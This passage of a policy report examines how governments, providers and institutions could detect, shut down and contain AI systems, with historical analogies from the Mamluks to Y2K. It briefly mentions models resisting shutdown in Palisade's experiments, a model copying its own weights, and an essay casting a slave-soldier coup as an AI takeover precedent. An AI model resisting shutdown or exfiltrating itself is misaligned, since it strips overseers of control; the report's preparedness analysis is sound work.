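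A proposed amendment would give the UK an explicit power to shut AI systems down. Officials could then write the procedure and rehearse it with providers before a crisis, instead of starting from a general emergency law during one. The amendment would not solve the problem of AI systems that run on servers abroad. Parliament would also need to decide how much evidence a shutdown order requires, how soon it expires, and who keeps essential services running while it is in force.

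The UK's weakness may be that ministers would learn of an AI emergency too late to use emergency powers effectively. In a 2024 study of incident reporting, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the government had no central, up-to-date picture of AI failures. Each British regulator covers its own industry, so a fault in a general-purpose model might reach a medical regulator, a financial regulator and a police force as three unrelated complaints. The centre recommended that the government start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, ask regulators where the worst gaps are, and build a team that can investigate and respond.

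### The European Commission's power over models

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers designed more specifically for AI. The Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These powers took effect in August 2026. A developer that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

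The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights to an unauthorised location.

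This power is better suited to a fault that develops over weeks than to an agent that is misdirecting convoys and must be stopped within hours. The Commission may first open a dialogue with the developer, and the Act does not require an emergency decision within a set number of hours. A recall also would not retrieve copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

Europe's dependence on American providers makes it awkward for the Commission to withdraw a model. The European hospitals and ministries that used it would bear most of the disruption, while the developer would lose one market. The Commission could reduce this problem by checking, before any emergency, which essential services could carry on without each major model.

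### China's plan and technical guide

China added AI to its general emergency planning in February 2025, when it revised its National Emergency Response Plan. The plan covers natural disasters, accidents, public-health emergencies and threats to public order. It grades emergencies into four levels, and provincial authorities normally lead the response to the two most serious. The plan lists AI safety among the risks that authorities should monitor better. This listing gives officials a clear reason to prepare but no technical guidance on how to contain an AI agent.

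A technical guide on security emergencies in generative AI services followed in September 2025. It grades incidents by severity and describes how providers should prepare for, monitor, respond to and review them. The guide is advisory, but under binding rules in force since 2023, Chinese regulators can order a provider of public generative AI services to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Operators of critical networks must also report a major network incident within one hour, far sooner than Californian law requires.

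On paper, China therefore has fewer gaps between a report and an order than the United States. The same authority could easily abuse its power, because a Chinese provider is much less likely to defeat the government in court than Anthropic was in California. Fast reporting also depends on people being willing to tell their superiors bad news. A manager who expects to be punished for an incident may spend the first hour deciding whether it counts as major.

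### Proposals for preparedness

Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND, divide the response to loss of control into detection, escalation and containment. Because there are no clear thresholds for escalation yet, they recommend that governments and developers agree on warning signs and rehearse the response together. This addresses a common failure in emergencies, where several people each know part of what is happening and assume someone else has alerted the minister.

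Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, focus more on what happens before detection. They would limit where an institution deploys an AI system, what it can do there and which permissions it has. These limits work even if nobody can recognise a dangerous goal, and an institution can impose them immediately. They hinder the institution more as it relies on the system for more, because a system with few permissions cannot do much of the work.

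In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Akash Wasil and three co-authors examined whether the US government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. They considered three scenarios: a powerful system escapes human control, a foreign state steals a model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. These scenarios need different responses. Cutting off access at the provider could help with the first and third, but it wouldn't stop a foreign state from using a stolen copy. Officials who had rehearsed only one scenario could easily choose the wrong response.

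The three proposals fit together fairly well. Apollo's limits make an emergency less likely and easier to contain, RAND's thresholds define when to call for help, and Wasil's scenarios test whether the people called can respond effectively. However, all three argue mostly by analogy with other kinds of emergency, and there is little evidence yet about which measures would work best for AI. A government could gather some through a joint exercise, in which a provider suspends a harmless test model across several volunteer institutions without telling their staff when. The exercise would measure when each institution noticed, whom it called and how much work it completed without the model.

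Such an exercise should include a false alarm. If participants know that every drill ends with a justified shutdown, they learn to shut down quickly and get no practice in deciding not to. Organisers could give half the teams evidence of a dangerous model and the other half evidence of an ordinary cloud outage, then compare their decisions.

### Warning other countries

When a provider shuts down a model on its own servers, every country that uses those servers loses access, so a national decision can cause an emergency abroad. A foreign hospital would want to know whether its model would be down for an hour or a month. A foreign government would also want to know what the model had been doing before it stopped, because copies might still be running in its country.

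No treaty specifically obliges governments to send such a warning about AI. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. If an agent from one country attacked a network in the other, the channel could help the victim, who might otherwise mistake a company's failed test for a deliberate operation by the other government. For the channel to be useful at any hour, both countries would need to keep named officials on duty and agree on which incidents warrant a call.

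A government whose AI system accidentally attacks another country's networks will be reluctant to warn that country. The warning may reveal a weakness that the other government could exploit, and that government may suspect that the story is false. The first message could give only the time of the attack, the affected networks and a request not to retaliate, without disclosing the technical method. This would not prove that the attack was an accident, but it would give both governments a reason to investigate before responding.

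At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, researchers from China and Western countries called for agreements under which national AI safety authorities would coordinate incident reports, warning thresholds and contingency plans. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common format for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. The format makes incidents in different countries easier to compare, but it doesn't oblige anyone to report them.

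### Exercises inside AI companies

A government relies on the provider's staff to carry out its orders, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to practise for emergencies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for safety drills at least once a year. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 committed it to exercises for several emergencies, including the theft of model weights and a severe vulnerability that required it to restrict access to a model. Both companies have since rewritten these documents.

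The promises did not include publishing how long each exercise took or what failed. OpenAI disclosed some of what failed when it attacked its own research environments during its September pause, but that exercise tested only the containment of agents in research. It does not show how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a model from thousands of customers, or what would happen to the work those customers had already delegated to it.

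A company has reason to keep some drill results private, because a list of weak points would help an attacker. It could still give regulators the full results and tell customers how long it took to suspend an agent in the last drill and how many queued jobs ran after the order to suspend it.

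## Historical analogies and what each can show

No government is known to have shut down an AI system that an essential service could not work without, so people trying to predict how a shutdown would go look for historical precedents. They cite slave armies that seized power, a worldwide software fault, and institutions that nobody could get rid of. These precedents are limited as evidence because one can be found for almost any prediction.

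Three questions help to separate a useful analogy from a merely colourful one:

1. Which feature does the case share with an institution that depends on AI?
2. Did that feature cause the outcome, or was it just present?
3. Which difference could reverse the conclusion?

Ukrainian crews restored power quickly in 2015 because they had manual controls, so a utility that has removed its own should expect a slower recovery. Similarly, stock-market halts and reactor shutdowns are good models for AI only where somebody can measure the danger as it develops.

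Even a good analogy can show only that something is possible. It is weak evidence of how often that thing happens, because people tend to remember the cases that ended dramatically.

### Two early warnings

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has destroyed its machines. A scholar there had argued that machines were developing far faster than living things and that the people who tended them were becoming their servants. His readers argued for several years about whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen used, before they agreed on a cutoff and destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years.

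Butler's scholar admits that people could not give up all their machines at once. He says that without any tools, or the knowledge to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. He therefore wants to destroy the machines that people can spare, before their dependence gets worse.

Butler did not intend this as a forecast. In the preface to the second edition, he called the argument an example of the "specious misuse of analogy" and was surprised that no reviewer had spotted his target. He invented the country, so it provides no evidence about cause and effect. But the scholar's point about the six weeks doesn't need such evidence, because a society can depend on its machines too heavily to remove them even if the machines have no desires.

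The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Science* in 1960 that a machine that learns can find strategies its designer did not foresee. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, for example, had learned to beat Samuel. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but the machine might act before they understood it, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He argued that if nobody can interfere once the machine has started, its operators had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the right purpose.

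Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and only carries out what people have put into it. His reply addresses fears about a machine's motives, but Wiener's argument was that people might not be able to intervene in time. The UK flight-plan software had no will, yet it shut down before anyone could intervene.

Wiener's argument doesn't depend on an analogy, so an institution can check it directly by comparing the time staff need to notice and stop an action with the time the action takes to do harm. In OpenAI's chatbot incident of September 2026, for example, detection was fast but stopping the run was slow. The argument is weaker for slow decisions, such as an annual supply plan, where staff have time to act if they notice the fault.

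Wiener also compared intelligent machines with slaves. He wrote that a master wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but that the two qualities conflict, and that a clever Greek slave must often have controlled a less intelligent Roman owner. This was a guess about private households. Historians know much more about the Mamluks, the slave soldiers who took over Egypt in 1250.

### The Mamluks

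From the ninth century, Muslim rulers bought boys, many of them Turkic, from outside their lands, converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalry and usually freed them afterwards. These soldiers were called *mamluks*, from the Arabic for "owned". The rulers expected them to be loyal because they had no local family or tribe. But as early as 861, Turkish soldiers murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and over the next nine years soldiers overthrew several of his successors.

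Saladin's family, the Ayyubids, ruled Egypt and much of Syria. Al-Salih Ayyub relied on mamluks more than his predecessors had because most of his free troops had deserted him in 1239, while his mamluks stayed. After he took Egypt the following year, he bought perhaps 800 to 1,000 more and housed a regiment, the Bahriyya, on an island in the Nile.

Al-Salih died in November 1249, while King Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, and a few officials hid his death and kept the government running. The Bahriyya helped defeat the crusaders in February 1250, and the Egyptians captured Louis in April. By then al-Salih's son Turanshah had arrived from what is now south-eastern Turkey. He gave important posts to his own followers and threatened his father's officers. On 2 May a group of mamluks killed him. Shajar al-Durr ruled for about three months. A mamluk officer named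 Aybak then took over, with an Ayyubid child as nominal co-ruler.

A 2025 essay presents these events as a precedent for an AI takeover. It compares the mamluks' training to the training that makes AI models obedient, and likens Turanshah's threat against them to an attempted shutdown. The mamluks later controlled the purchase and training of new recruits, which the essay compares to an AI system copying itself. Though partly comic in tone, the essay seriously argues that early good behaviour does not guarantee good behaviour later.

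The essay gets the outline right, but three details weaken the comparison:

- It describes the mamluks capturing Louis while al-Salih lay dying in Cairo. He had died months earlier, in his camp at Mansura. The mamluks had been loyal to the man who bought them, and they killed an heir whom they hardly knew.
- It describes a coordinated takeover. Aybak had the leader of the Bahriyya murdered in 1254, and many of the regiment fled to Syria, where Ayyubid princes still ruled. Robert Irwin's history of the early Mamluk sultanate, *The Middle East in the Middle Ages* (1986), describes years of fighting between factions before Baybars secured the throne in the 1260s.
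- It says that only former slaves could join the ruling class, and mentions freeborn sons as exceptions in a footnote. The exceptions were large. The sultan Qalawun and his descendants held the throne from 1279 to 1382 with only short interruptions.

In both cases, a ruler depends on a capable force that he cannot replace during a crisis. That dependence contributed to the outcome, since nobody else in the camp was strong enough to protect Turanshah. But the mamluks also needed a motive, and Turanshah gave them one by threatening men who feared for their positions and lives.

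The difference in physical control could reverse the conclusion. The mamluks had their own horses and weapons, but a provider can cut off an institution's access to a rented AI model in an evening, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The comparison would be closer if an AI system controlled the accounts, computers or security staff needed to remove it.

Turanshah inherited an army whose loyalties he had never tested. His case suggests that a manager who takes over an AI agent should check, before relying on it, whether it accepts the new manager's orders and whether the previous manager still controls any accounts.

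### The Janissaries

The Ottoman sultans had a similar problem for much longer. They created the Janissaries, an infantry corps, in the fourteenth century, and for a long time filled it with boys taken from Christian families in the Balkans. The corps became strong enough to block attempts to reform or replace it:

| Year | What the government tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1622 | Osman II was believed to be planning a new army | Rebellious soldiers deposed him, and he was killed |
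| 1807 | Selim III had built a separate army on European lines | Rebels forced him to disband it and then deposed him |
| 1808 | The grand vizier, Alemdar Mustafa, revived the new army | The Janissaries rebelled, and he died in the fighting |
| 1826 | Mahmud II announced a new drilled force | The Janissaries rebelled; loyal artillery shelled their barracks, and he abolished the corps |

The common explanation that Mahmud succeeded because he had built another force is only partly right, since Selim had one too. Mahmud also spent years promoting loyal officers inside the Janissaries and winning over religious leaders. The artillery was ready when he needed it, but the new infantry had barely begun to train.

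When the Ottoman sultan Mahmud II abolished the Janissaries in 1826, his forces killed thousands of them. Two years later he had to fight Russia with a half-trained army, which lost. A replacement strong enough to remove an old system may still be too weak to do that system's work.

The abolition of the Janissaries in 1826 is a better analogy for institutional dependence than the coup of 1250, because it followed earlier attempts against the same corps. Together, these attempts show that a second force was useful but insufficient without political support. By 1826, however, the Janissaries were hardly a slave army. The levy of Christian boys had lapsed more than a century earlier, and many members were tradesmen with families in the city. Historians including Baki Tezcan have argued that the corps also checked the sultan's power. Removing it therefore solved a problem for the sultan, but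 not necessarily for everyone else.

An AI system's users and suppliers may want to keep it, so a manager who plans to withdraw it should have a working replacement and speak to the people who would lose most.

### The limits of comparing enslaved people with software

Both analogies put software in the place of enslaved people and the user in the place of their owner. An institution normally has the right to switch off its software, but no sultan had the right to own the boys he bought. Anyone who sees the coup of 1250 simply as a failure of control takes the slaveholder's point of view, from which a better way of keeping people enslaved would be a solution. The 2025 essay warns against concluding that using AI agents is like owning slave soldiers, but its argument relies on that likeness.

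A captured boy had a family, a language and a fear of death before anybody trained him, so it is easy to understand why he wanted safety or pay. An AI agent may not want anything comparable. In Palisade's shutdown experiments, for example, some models that resisted shutdown may only have been trying to finish their task.

Mamluks needed years in the same barracks before they trusted one another enough to conspire. Copies of an AI model can behave alike without any trust or contact between them, because they are the same program. The analogy makes a plot look more likely than the evidence justifies, and it draws attention away from the risk that thousands of copies will make the same mistake.

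Some philosophers think AI systems could have interests that matter morally. A comparison that starts by treating them as slaves can't settle that question.

### The year 2000 date fault

The year 2000 fault, or Y2K, forced thousands of institutions to find out what they depended on, though it involved no disobedience. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits. Loeb (2024) explains in *Y2K Sent A Warning* that a computer could work out the age of someone born in 1939 by subtracting 39 from 99 and getting 60. In 2000 it would subtract 39 from 00 and get −39. Some programs would then produce nonsense, and others would stop.

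In 1998 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned that airlines might have to ground or delay flights if nobody corrected the Y2K date fault. The fault also affected the controllers that ran factory equipment. Y2K was a common-mode failure on a very large scale, because a backup controller usually had the same design as the main one and so would fail at the same moment.

*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how institutions dealt with the Y2K computer date problem. Thomas led Y2K services internationally for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche and later audited the Y2K programme at NATS, the UK air traffic company. Each organisation first had to list its systems, and one oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. When Thomas addressed 60 IT directors from one large British group, none was confident that they could rebuild their key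 systems without introducing errors, typically because former employees had kept the latest versions in their own directories.

Programmers then had two main ways to repair a system they wanted to keep. They could expand every year to four digits, which was clear but expensive because all the connected programs and files had to change together. Or they could use "windowing", in which the program inferred the century from the two digits. It might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper, but companies that exchanged data had to choose the same window. If one read 25 as 2025 and the other as 1925, an order between them could fail even though each company's repair worked on its own. Windowing also only postponed the fault until dates passed the end of the window.

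The best test for the Year 2000 bug was to set a system's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. When a Swedish nuclear operator tried it in 1998, its reactor shut down. Both companies found the problem more than a year before 2000.

Contingency plans were meant to cover the faults that testing missed. *Managing ICT Risk*, a National Academies study of the US Air Force, found that existing plans were poor. They covered single units rather than the whole base, staff rarely reviewed them, and some bases could not find theirs. Most amounted to doing the work with pen and paper. Air Force leaders had to build a plan around what each unit needed from the others, and had trouble determining where those dependencies ended.

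### Success or exaggeration

Very little went badly wrong on 1 January 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, counted hundreds of reported faults in the first two months, most of which were fixed quickly. It put US spending at about $100 billion and judged the effort justified.

The Australian economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), called most of the worldwide Y2K spending unproductive or at least misdirected. His strongest reason, given in a blog post the same year, *Mini Y2K on the way*, was that countries that had done almost nothing to prepare were unaffected. If the danger had been as great as people claimed, those countries should have suffered.

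Defenders of the work can partly explain the mild outcome abroad. The Conversation points out that suppliers sent their software repairs all over the world, so countries that did not prepare benefited from those that did. Thomas adds that automated tools cut the cost of repair from $1 or $2 a line of code to a few pennies, which let late starters catch up. The Senate committee thought that forecasters had also misjudged how automated other countries were and how much repair work those countries did in the last two months. Even so, it found the outcome "somewhat surprising".

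Everyone in this dispute had a stake in the answer. Thomas had sold Y2K services, the committee was judging a campaign it had supported, and Quiggin had mocked the scare in 1999. Thomas does concede that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. In a later post, *Y2K*, Quiggin complains that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits of different responses. This lack of research is probably the main reason the dispute has lasted.

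The evidence best supports the view that the Y2K fault was real, since it appeared repeatedly in tests, but that some of the effort to fix it was misdirected. In late 1998 and early 1999, for example, experts expected 2–3% of the computer chips built into equipment to fail, but by the end of 1999 the estimate had fallen to 0.001%. If checking a chip cost £50, finding one faulty chip would have cost about £1,700 to £2,500 at the earlier rate and £5 million at the later one. Institutions might still have checked the chips in a reactor at that price, but not those in a sprinkler.

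The Air Force had trouble making such distinctions because its leaders would accept no risk. Staff at one base spent months on an inventory that included checking whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was ready for 2000. Headquarters demanded reports on minor systems whose users said they would manage with pencil and paper if anything broke. An institution that treats every AI tool as critical could waste its effort the same way.

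Quiggin thought governments had too hastily dismissed "fix on failure", a cheaper policy of repairing systems only after they fail, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. This is sensible for a bus-ticket machine, where failure is obvious and does little harm, but it would be a bad policy for a system that keeps running with wrong outputs. For example, software used by nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000, and more than 150 received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Thomas says people recognised the fault only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected births.

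### A known date and an unknown one

The Australian Treasury observed at the time that firms could plan because the timing of Y2K was "known precisely". An institution preparing for trouble with AI has much less to go on:

| | Year 2000 fault | AI system that departs from its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | On a date known decades ahead | At any time, perhaps days before anyone notices |
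| What to look for | Mostly years stored as two digits | Several possible causes, some inside a model that the institution cannot inspect |
| How to test for it | Set the clock forward | Try many situations, though the system may behave differently in service |
| When the work ends | Soon after the date passes, apart from temporary repairs | Never, because models and their connections keep changing |

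John Koskinen, who ran the US government's Y2K effort, recommended its methods for other challenges with an "immutable deadline" (*The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, Government Executive, 2020). The Y2K deadline helped him because nobody could postpone it. AI has no equivalent deadline, so managers can keep postponing drills.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, whose date nobody could have known in advance, is closer to what an institution should expect from AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. Loeb sees the outage as evidence that people forgot the lesson of Y2K because the Y2K repairs had worked.

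The inventories and contingency plans do carry over to AI, since they are useful whatever the cause of a failure. Quick warnings to others also carry over. On 31 December 1996, a leap-year error shut down an aluminium plant and damaged its equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard the news in time and prevented the same failure with a manual override.

But institutions would have to keep this work going. The National Research Council's *Technology Risk as a Socially Embedded Issue* (2007), another part of the Air Force study, found that temporary organisations with temporary money had run the Y2K effort. When they closed, no permanent organisation was responsible for the policies they had developed. That was wasteful after Y2K, but it would be a much more serious mistake with AI, because an inventory of agents might be out of date within weeks.

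### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

In the US air traffic controllers' strike, unlike the date fault and the CrowdStrike update, people refused an order. This comparison does not come from the literature on AI, and this report uses it only as an example of what it takes to replace an essential workforce at short notice.

On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 US air traffic controllers, roughly three-quarters of the total, walked out over pay and working conditions. Federal law prohibited them from striking. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed the more than 11,000 who had not.

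The government could do this because it had a plan. Aviation officials cut the number of flights, and supervisors, military controllers and the controllers who had stayed at work handled the rest. Airlines flew about half their normal schedule at first and well over half soon after. But restrictions at the busiest airports lasted into 1983, and the system was short of fully qualified controllers for years because new ones took a long time to train.

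The US government kept around half of its capacity after losing three-quarters of its air traffic controllers, but the staff who stood in for the UK's flight-plan software in 2023 managed less than 8% of its rate at busy times. This is probably because the American supervisors had been controllers themselves and were taking over work that people already did, whereas the British staff had to do by hand what a computer normally did. An institution that replaces its planners with AI will probably be closer to the British position, especially once the managers who used to be planners have retired.

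The strike is a poor guide to containment because the controllers announced their refusal and left their posts. In the terms used for AI systems, the workforce was unavailable, and other people could take over without having to contain it first. The controllers also had grievances and families, and many of them lost their careers. A government considering dismissals has to weigh these human consequences, which don't arise when a manager switches off a routing program.

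### Institutions that became hard to remove

A catalogue of historical precedents for disasters with superintelligent AI, written with extensive help from an AI system, includes a group of cases about entrenchment. In these cases, people keep a flawed system because removing it looks worse than living with it. They are more relevant to dependence than the catalogue's many conquests and coups because the system does not have to resist anyone.

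Large banks are the strongest example. In 2008, regulators had the legal power to close failing banks, but governments rescued several because the economy needed their payments and loans. The shared feature, an essential function that nobody else could take over in time, caused this outcome. Governments then required large banks to write "living wills", plans for closing the bank while its essential services continue, similar to the exit plans that DORA requires for suppliers. Such plans do not guarantee an orderly closure. When Credit Suisse failed in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it down but arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead.

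The catalogue also cites the Border Gateway Protocol, the rules networks use to exchange information about where to send internet traffic. Engineers designed it in 1989 on the assumption that networks could trust each other, and nobody can switch it off without disconnecting the internet. But the catalogue understates what can be done, because network operators have gradually added cryptographic records that help others reject false routes. By 2024 these records covered about half of all routes. An institution may be able to make an entrenched AI system safer in the same way, by restricting its permissions one connection at a time while it keeps running.

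A more recent example is OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched a successor. Users who had grown attached to the old model or built their work around it protested, and the company brought it back within days. This shows that users can make a provider reverse a withdrawal without any action by the model. It does not show that the model was impossible to remove, since OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT the following February.

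The catalogue's main weakness is that it omits systems that people managed to replace. In 1967, after about four years of preparation, Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in a single night, although every driver, bus and road sign had depended on the old rule. How entrenched a system is therefore depends on cost and preparation as well as on how widely people use it. An AI model may be easier to replace than a bank if another product can do the same work. Replacing it will be harder if the institution has lost the staff who understood the work.

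An institution can sometimes reduce its dependence on a system without removing it. The National Research Council describes an airline that gave its maintenance staff an expert system, a program that made decisions using rules drawn from specialists. Mechanical problems increased, apparently because staff relied on the program more than on their own experience and observation. The airline then changed the software to provide information instead of decisions, and only when asked. Maintenance quality rose again. The account is brief and doesn't include the airline's name or any figures, but the change would be easy for a logistics office to try while it still has planners who can make the decisions.
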